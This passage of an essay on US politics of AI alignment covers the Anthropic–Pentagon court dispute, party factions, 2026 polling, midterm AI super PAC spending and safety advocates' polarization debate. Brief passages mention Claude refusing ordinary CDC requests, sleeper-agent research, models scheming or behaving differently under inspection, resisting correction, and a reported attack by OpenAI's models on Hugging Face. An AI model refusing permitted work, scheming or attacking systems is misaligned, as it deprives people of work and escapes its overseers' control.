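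Alignment came up indirectly in the appeals court. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of written principles it calls a constitution, and Katsas counted this training among the restrictions that could stop Claude from doing what the government wants. He noted that built-in restrictions had already blocked requests from government users. Lin looked at one such incident, in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

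The usual definition of alignment assumes that a system's developers and users want roughly the same thing, but the Pentagon feared a model that would follow its developer too faithfully. In its court filings it described the risk that Anthropic might secretly alter a future Claude to reflect the company's "moral and policy judgments". Research on sleeper agents gives that fear some basis, but it applies equally to a model from any supplier. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading a future secretary could probably call almost any of these companies a supply chain risk.

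At the hearing in May, the judges came closer to discussing misalignment itself. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao as saying, "This is a fundamental black box." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports Katsas's observation that the Pentagon would still have a concern without a kill switch, because "the model is unpredictable". An alignment researcher would say much the same but would conclude that the Pentagon should be wary of every such model, whereas in this case the point became a reason to distrust one company. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned that Anthropic might draw new red lines.

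Neither court had to decide whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough to choose targets. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors and that none had ever raised the same concerns. A replacement model without the two limits could still make too many mistakes, or pursue a goal that neither its maker nor the Pentagon intended. Allowing the Pentagon "all lawful uses" of a model sets no limit on how often the model may be wrong.

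## How the American parties took sides

In 2023 neither American party had a settled position on misaligned AI. That September Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences for the most capable models, "safety brakes" on systems that make important decisions about people, and strict limits on AI for children in their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. In April 2024 two Republican senators, a Democrat and an independent proposed federal oversight of frontier models. According to Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, they wanted to reduce biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. They did not include loss of control, which usually appears in such lists.

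Most voters had never thought about what goals a neural network might acquire in training, but many already had strong feelings about censorship, big companies and Washington's power over the states, so politicians explained AI in terms of those issues. As a result, "AI safety" came to mean different things even to members of the same party.

One rough way to tell whether a politician is worried about misalignment itself is to imagine that every AI system reliably did what its developers and users intended. If the politician's demand would make just as much sense in that world, the worry is about something else.

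### Censorship and "woke AI"

In December 2023 Trump promised a crowd in Iowa that he would cancel Biden's AI order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. Republicans accused the order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" in their July 2024 platform. Biden's drafters had made this attack easier by including a section on equity and civil rights, and by listing "harmful or discriminatory outputs" in their definition of red-teaming, next to the unforeseen behaviour that worries alignment researchers. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and three days later called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The revocation also ended developers' duty to report any tests for self-replication, which neither the Iowa promise nor the platform had mentioned.

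In February Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He mocked image generators that portrayed George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship. He worried about a model's values only if somebody had put them there.

His example was Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 drew America's founders as people of various races. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not accounted for prompts where that was plainly wrong. This was goal misspecification, in the terms of the 2016 research plan. The complaint about woke AI is therefore technically closer to the alignment problem than most of what senators say about biological weapons. But the critics blamed the engineers' politics and wanted different engineers or different instructions,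 which would not fix a goal that nobody chose.

Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", lets agencies buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A vendor can show this by disclosing, for example, its evaluations or its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. Alignment researchers would like to see the same documents, but officials will check them for political slant. The order is not aimed at misalignment, since a model that did exactly what a partisan developer and partisan users wanted would be aligned and would still break the rule.

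Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, put both worries into one bill. In *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she promised a single federal rulebook to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that she wants yearly outside audits of high-risk systems for discrimination by political viewpoint. According to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), the full draft she published in March 2026 also includes Hawley's plan for the Energy Department to evaluate risks such as loss of control, along with quarterly reports on layoffs caused by AI and age checks for chatbots. The package is so broad that senators could vote for the loss-of-control evaluations without having a view on them, or defeat them because they object to the chatbot rules.

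### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them, usually to keep out competitors. Vance said in Paris that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

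There is some basis for the suspicion. In June 2026 OpenAI, the leading developer of chatbots, offered Congress a ready-made set of rules in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan (2026), in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Altman met congressional leaders that week. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were circulating a draft bill at the time. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists definitions of "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization". The timing shows that OpenAI had access, but not that it wrote any of the bill. OpenAI has also opposed some safety rules, including California's in 2024.

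People on the left also accuse AI companies of seeking regulation that serves their own interests, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Sacks wants fewer rules because he thinks the companies want them in order to shut out rivals. A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks the companies want to write the rules themselves, and in September 2026 it wrote to Senate leaders that "the government, not AI companies" should set binding safety standards (ARI 2026). Neither argument depends on whether misalignment is a real danger, since a company can profit from an accurate warning as well as from an exaggerated one.

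### California's Democrats disagree

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which came closer to regulating misalignment than anything then before Congress. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Misalignment was clearly part of the concern, because the shutdown requirement would be much less useful if every model behaved as intended.

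The Democratic majority in California's legislature passed the bill, but Democrats in Washington helped to defeat it. Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Eight California Democrats in the House, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Lofgren complained that it was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected "demonstrable" ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Lutnick, a Republican, also used the word "demonstrable" a year later when he told CAISI which risks to study, but he meant very different risks. Other opponents worried about the bill's effect on start-ups and open-source developers. Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Trump, supported the bill.

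Newsom vetoed Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The following year he signed Wiener's milder Senate Bill 53, which relies on disclosure and incident reports. Khanna's position shifted too, and by June 2025 he was asking Anthropic about compulsory outside checks.

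### Who gets to regulate

As more states passed AI laws, developers asked Congress for preemption, a federal law that would override the state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the provision from the bill. She was mainly concerned about children and about musicians, whose voices Tennessee law protects from AI imitation.

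Cruz tried again that September. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) described his plan as a "light-touch" approach that could override state rules. CFO Dive recounts that in December Trump signed an order against what he called "onerous" state AI laws. He objected, among other things, that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers, which connected preemption to the quarrel over woke AI.

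Supporters of preemption argue that dozens of different laws would be hard to obey. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The coalition that wrote to the Senate replied that Congress should set a minimum and let states go further. The two sides could have the same argument about privacy or car emissions, since it doesn't require a view on what goals an AI model has.

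The preemption dispute could still matter a great deal for misalignment. California's Senate Bill 53 is one of the few American laws that impose any duty concerning loss of control. If Congress overrode it and put nothing comparable in its place, that duty would disappear as a side effect of a dispute about states' rights. But preemption is probably the most valuable thing Congress can offer developers, so supporters of safety testing can offer it in exchange for testing requirements. Senate negotiators were working on such a trade in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, give developers a legal duty of care, and let the government block models it considered unsafe.

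### Distrust of technology companies

Hawley spent years attacking technology companies over children's safety, privacy and the silencing of conservatives before he took up advanced AI. In September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced the bill that Blackburn later borrowed. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight based on the test results. The secretary would have to consider "self-replication capabilities" and "scheming behaviors". Researchers use "scheming" to mean that a model pursues hidden goals while pretending to cooperate. Its inclusion shows that the bill is concerned with misalignment, whatever led Hawley to the issue.

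The coalition's letter shows distrust of AI companies on both the left and the right. Its signatories include Demand Progress Action, a progressive campaign group, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. They wrote that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", and complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Such distrust is more useful against secrecy than against the risks themselves. Independent audits can expose what a company hides, but an honest company that publishes everything can still build a misaligned model by accident, and its auditors may not know how to detect the fault.

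### September 2026

In the second week of September, a 27-year-old named Jacob Coxon quit his job at Anthropic because he thought the company was building something that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026), an article in *The American Conservative*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, called Coxon "correct" and put the chance of human extinction above 10%. A few days later Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI capabilities, and asked for government regulation and voluntary cooperation between companies. He cited the risks of mass economic disruption, cyberattacks, biological attacks and losing control of AI systems entirely.

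Altman and Musk supported the idea, as did nearly 1,400 other employees of frontier AI companies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed joint action by developers, with government incentives and monitoring, and promised more detail later. It also described the July attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face as one of several cases of "misaligned model activity". A few years earlier, a company would have been unlikely to use that phrase about its own products in a paper for governments.

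Trump was not persuaded. On 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Basu (2026) in *Washington's AI paralysis*. The next day he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and called AI risk a "HOAX". He has also called climate change and the investigation of his ties to Russia hoaxes, so his supporters already knew what sort of people he was accusing. According to Nicastro, the president's allies made beating China their main argument and effective altruism their domestic enemy. In 2023 the critics of effective altruism had mostly been researchers who thought it distracted Congress from bias and misinformation.

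Sacks, who had left his post by then, gave a more careful answer. He said that if OpenAI and Anthropic think AI is moving too fast, they can slow down on their own without using Washington to slow their competitors. This is a fair challenge to the companies' sincerity, and a general slowdown would also protect whoever is ahead. But a company that stops alone loses ground to the others, and competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Companies could be expected to ask for government help whether or not they were sincere, so the request is weak evidence of their motives.

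House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated Sacks's argument and rejected an emergency moratorium. He said on NBC that he would call the House back to vote on AI rules "if we had the solution", but that Congress should not rush to regulate something it did not yet understand. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the big AI companies to meet first. Johnson did not call the danger a hoax, and his caution resembles the White House committee's in 2016. But he did not say what would have to happen before Congress should act.

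Other members of Congress wanted to act sooner, in very different ways:

- **Sanders and Casar.** Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, proposed to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and imprison violators for up to 20 years. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November that the ban would make existing AI systems illegal. By then Casar was giving priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.
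- **Thune and Klobuchar.** John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. The talks had reportedly reached an impasse by the next day.
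- **Hawley.** He opened an inquiry into AI's "existential risk".
- **Gallego and Van Hollen.** Two Democratic senators chose familiar tools. Ruben Gallego asked for a select committee with the power to subpoena witnesses, and Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews.

Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" until government could catch up. On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, were the main speakers at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington.

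None of this produced a law. By 16 September the chance to legislate before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Basu doubted that the parties would agree before 2029, since Trump could veto whatever they passed.

A House bill proposed that July would have let officials shut down or restrict risky models, filling the gap in the government's powers that the attack by OpenAI's models had exposed (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

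In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasizes her plan for government testing. On the day Cantwell announced her principles, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats will control Congress from January, and in December the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that they wanted to act on AI's rapid growth.

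### A framework without a signature

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that appeared in November, treats loss of control much as the United States treats nuclear material. It lists no author, sponsor or party. It reads like a politician's programme, and it complains that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring in commercial AI quickly, which suggests that a critic of the administration wrote it, but that is a guess.

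The proposal has three parts. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check it against real incidents. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading AI companies, as they do inside large banks and nuclear plants, with full access to models under development. Finally, AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to meet safety standards like those for weapons, and companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties.

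The nuclear comparison has one advantage over the lists in Biden's orders. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by how much harm an accident could do, so a similar scale could include a model that nobody is misusing. Assigning levels to models would be harder. Inspectors can weigh radioactive material, and it behaves the same whether or not they are present. They have no equivalent measurement for a model's tendency to resist correction, and a model may behave differently when it is inspected. The proposal's other precedent, the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs, is probably a better fit because those levels depend on how an organism behaves as well as how much of it there is.

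The quarrels described above seem to have shaped the proposal's wording. The examiners would be "strictly focused on national security, not content moderation", presumably to reassure conservatives who think safety officials are censors. They would check that safeguards match a model's risk and protect the model "from theft and misuse". That phrase omits loss of control, although the proposal's hazard scale includes it. The proposal also doesn't set a hazard level at which a company would have to stop training.

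### Where the factions stand

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide from the broadcaster NPR, describes a debate among many competing voices rather than two sides. The table covers the politicians who have taken the clearest positions.

| Faction | Main demand | Older quarrel | Is misalignment the concern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Sacks | Few rules, faster building | China, censorship, regulatory capture | No |
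| Johnson | A summit before any law | Hasty regulation | Hard to tell |
| Blackburn | One federal rulebook with protections | Children, musicians, bias against conservatives | Mostly no, though her draft borrows Hawley's tests |
| Hawley | Federal tests and an inquiry | Power of technology companies | Yes, in his testing bill |
| Thune and Klobuchar | Compulsory testing and reporting | None obvious | In part, as one catastrophic risk among several |
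| Cantwell | A federal testing role | Consumer protection | In part, beside other harms |
| Sanders and Casar | A ban and a pause | Power of the very rich | Yes, but not only |
| Pelosi and Lofgren, 2024 | No state law on frontier models | Innovation and present-day harms | No |

Sanders is the hardest to classify. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly would still alarm him, because the owners would be a few billionaires, so a breakthrough in alignment research would not remove his reason for wanting a ban. By contrast, much of the purpose of Hawley's testing bill would be met if researchers learned to prove that a model was not scheming, though he would still have his complaints about chatbots and children.

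## Voters, campaign money and the risk of polarization

On 14 September 2026, Trump called AI risk a hoax. Two days later, Politico published a poll in which 60% of his 2024 voters saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Voters are much less divided over AI than their leaders, but liberals and conservatives have moved apart since 2023. Supporters and opponents of AI regulation spent tens of millions of dollars on that autumn's midterm elections, and safety advocates disagree about whether siding with a party helps or ruins their cause.

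### Worry in both parties

Politico surveyed more than 2,000 adults about the risk of AI destroying humanity. According to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate chance of this, only 10 points more than Trump's voters. The 17% of respondents who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out came equally from both camps. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary that 63% saw a "real possibility" of AI destroying humanity. That wording may make respondents sound surer than they were, since a moderate chance could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another.

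Other pollsters worded their questions differently and also found widespread worry. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Because the question said "potentially", people could express concern without thinking the threat was likely. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Voters therefore rank misuse above misalignment, much as officials do.

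In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC from 24 to 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", and about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters over six days ending on 5 October and found that 62% feared AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future (reported by Taiwan's 商傳媒 in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待*, 2026). An even larger share, 84%, saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60% for illegal immigration (International Business Times, *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules*, 2026).

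The table shows how far the parties differed, with the smallest difference first. The Politico rows compare Harris voters with Trump voters.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Developers should pause (Politico) | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly (Reuters/Ipsos, October) | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
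| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 points |
| Government should limit data-centre construction (Reuters/Ipsos, October) | 69% | 43% | 26 points |

The parties agree more on whether the danger exists than on what to do about it. But few Republican voters share Trump's view that AI needs no guardrails. POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports a May poll in which 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulations or broad principles.

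Many voters also don't associate good AI policy with either party. A July report by Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on the subject. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

### What people would give up for caution

Support for caution tends to fall as it requires greater sacrifices. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports on an earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September. In that poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good, 13% said it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. In Politico's poll, 48%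 favoured an outright pause. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although most had just said that AI might destroy humanity.

The Reuters/Ipsos and Politico polls don't show whether mentioning China changes people's minds, because their questions also differed in other ways. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, which did not name China, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Respondents were far more divided in Politico's poll, which asked about keeping a lead over other countries, including China. But Politico also told people what they might lose, while Reuters/Ipsos asked them to rank two good things, so they could choose safety without imagining that the country would lose anything. To isolate the effect of the word "China",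 a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask both halves the same question, naming China in only one.

China seems to matter less to most voters than to the politicians who talk about an AI race. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half called competing with China highly important, compared with 8 in 10 for human control. Respondents could rate both highly, since they did not have to choose between them. Republicans gave competition with China more weight than Democrats did, so describing AI as a race probably works better on Republicans.

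Worry also has little political effect if people vote on other issues. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, reported in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI in their top two, and only about 2% thought it was likely and did rank AI there. The summer's accidents and September's warnings may have raised these numbers. By 20 September, 69% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

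### Liberals have become more worried

The best comparison with 2023 comes from the polling company YouGov. On 20 November of that year, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were, "if at all", about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 answers on this subject with recent ones:

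| | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals concerned | 42% | 61% | Up 19 points |
| Conservatives concerned | 45% | 44% | Down 1 point |

This looks like the start of partisan sorting. Conservatives are about as worried as before, but liberals have overtaken them.

In *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, an online discussion among safety advocates, one participant argued that YouGov probably biases its results by asking people how concerned they are, "if at all". That wording could inflate reported concern in any year, but it doesn't easily explain why only liberals' answers changed.

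Comparing polls that asked different questions can be badly misleading. In another early survey, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and a quarter said the same about an alien invasion. The gap between that 44% and Jain's 27% is more likely to come from how YouGov asked the question than from a sharp fall in fear of AI, because "somewhat likely" is easy to agree with in a list of possible catastrophes.

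The political difference may be recent. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a group that makes tools for better reasoning, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. However, its score combined 16 worries, so it could have missed a division over extinction alone. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. That 9-point gap is roughly half the gap between liberals and conservatives on AI, although party and ideology differ.

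### Who paid for the midterm campaigns

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses Transformer's campaign finance tracker and reports that super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by 6 November 2026. Opponents of strict regulation spent $27.9 million of this and supporters spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker and reports spending of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

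| Network | Main donors | What it wanted | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Light regulation, and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost the three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit; Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
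| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI companies' money "toxic" and Democrats the party that opposes it | All their targets lost |

Gage calls the groups in the last row AI populists. They think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself, so they would probably campaign just as hard if every model were perfectly aligned. Counting their money as "pro-safety" exaggerates how much was spent out of concern about misalignment.

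The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. By either tracker's count, this primary accounted for more than a quarter of the AI super PACs' spending. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

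By the autumn, the industry's groups had changed tactics because of a backlash in both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Press accounts put its spending on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, at $4.8 million. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

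*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency and AI industries' super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. These figures combine the two industries, so they show little about AI money alone. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that the same groups could still claim many victories because they never lost in safe seats, where their candidates were always going to win.

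### Why the results were not a verdict on alignment

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. They would probably have done well whatever the AI groups spent, since Pew put Trump's approval rating at 34% in July. In late September, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead 51% to 39%. Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy said independents were siding with them on the economy, international conflicts and AI.

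The candidates' party predicts the results much better than which network supported them. Gage names 13 general-election candidates whom Leading the Future or Public First backed in its main contests. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks reversed their usual sides. Leading the Future, the industry's network, supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who defeated Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First.

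The populists' perfect record calls for the same caution. Gage counts 11 defeats for the 11 candidates they opposed, but this counts Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because he appears on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten people they opposed were Republicans, in a very bad year for the party. Gage also warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the wave against Republicans.

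Mike Rogers's defeat in Michigan is even harder to interpret. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group, spent about $1 million supporting him, although he had said in September that AI development must slow down. His loss probably wasn't a defeat for either the industry or the idea of a slowdown, though it could be counted as either.

Opposition to data centres also makes it harder to tell how many voters are worried about misaligned AI. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, and Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about them helped Democrats win. But people can object to a data centre's noise and power use even if its models do exactly what their developers intended. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but a person worried about electricity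 bills and a person worried about extinction would give the same answer to that question.

The elections show that supporting AI regulation is not politically dangerous, at least for a Democrat. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed safety bill, won Pelosi's old seat with Public First's support.

### The dispute among safety advocates

Some advocates fear that partisan groups will turn half the country against them. Most voters know little about misalignment, so they may judge the issue by who is talking about it. If the warnings come mainly from people who attack Republicans, Republican voters could dismiss them as campaigning, and their representatives would then have less reason to support safety bills. Democrats are about to control Congress, but they would still need Republican votes to override a Trump veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. Public First has one arm for each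 party because it wants both to treat the issue as their own.

On LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, garrison (2026) takes the opposite view in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, arguing that a politician who adopts a popular issue looks better and doesn't make the issue look worse. After Bernie Sanders came out against Flock surveillance cameras, many right-wingers shared his post to say they disliked him but agreed. Trump backed down on tariffs and on what garrison calls the occupation of Minneapolis, both times under intense partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular. Garrison thinks Trump may be the only person whose agreement is both necessary and sufficient for a pause, but that Trump is likely to move only if the issue becomes much more prominent, and many of the people with the biggest audiences are partisan.

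The Trump examples are about whether a president gives way, not whether his voters change their minds. Partisan attacks might push Trump into a concession while making Republican voters more suspicious of the cause. That trade-off would be worth accepting for an emergency pause, but not for a law that has to survive several changes of government.

People who worry about polarization find their best evidence in climate change. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright showed in 2008 that about half of both Democrats and Republicans had believed in 1997 that global warming was already having effects. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats believed it, but only about four in ten Republicans. Most of the change came from the left, much as in YouGov's AI polls. In a 2021 article on Republican backlash, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared news coverage with opinion polls and found that messages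 from Democratic leaders tended to come before growth in Republican scepticism. The timing alone doesn't prove that Democrats caused that growth, because other things were happening too, including a well-funded campaign against climate science.

Climate change was also a popular cause, but it still became a partisan issue. In 2008 the Republican Newt Gingrich appeared with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi in an advertisement calling for action on climate change. A few years later, as a presidential candidate, he said the advertisement was one of the dumbest things he had done.

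A 2021 experiment on vaccination is more encouraging. Sophia Pink and colleagues showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans messages about Covid-19 vaccines. Those who saw Republican leaders endorse the vaccine reported intentions to get it that were about 7% higher than among those who saw Democratic leaders endorse it, and about 6% higher than in a neutral group. The Republican endorsement therefore raised intentions a fair amount, while the Democratic one lowered them only slightly compared with no endorsement. If opinion on AI works the same way, advocates have more to gain from recruiting Republicans than from asking Democrats to keep quiet. But the experiment measured the effect of a single exposure, and years of hearing one party talk about AI could have a larger effect.

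The closest evidence about AI itself is Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), which found that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei about catastrophic risk were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. None of the three is a party leader, although Musk had campaigned for Trump, so conservatives were not simply following a party label. Respondents supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so an advocate could win conservative support for a "kill switch" without persuading anyone that a model might resist it. But voters who want the switch for other reasons might not notice if Congress passes a version that a misaligned model could get around.

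Garrison's argument fits data centres and jobs better than misalignment. Those issues are popular, people see the harms themselves, and criticism from the other party can hurt politicians who ignore them. Misalignment has fewer visible harms, and voters have to take much of the evidence on trust, which is when it matters most who the messenger is. The two camps also differ less in practice than in theory. Garrison wants donors to support right-wing groups that worry about AI too, and points out that organizations rarely refuse money because the donor also funds the other side.

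For Republicans the most influential messenger is Trump. In a 2019 study Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one, and many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. They have not yet followed him far on AI. Three weeks after he called the risk a hoax, 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, and a third said his administration was not taking the risks seriously enough. But three weeks is too short to tell whether opinion on AI will divide as opinion on climate change did over about a decade.

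## Treating loss of control as a danger to every state

American officials and politicians have mostly asked how AI might endanger the United States. But a system that escaped from a laboratory in California could do as much harm in Shanghai, and vice versa. Some scholars and scientists conclude that governments should treat loss of control as a threat to all of humanity, an approach Buzan and Wæver called macrosecuritization. Governments would then have a reason to restrain themselves as well as each other.

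### Sears's ten cases

Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, studied how often states have behaved this way. According to a tribute written after his death (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023), he defended his dissertation in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out and before any government had held a summit on AI safety.

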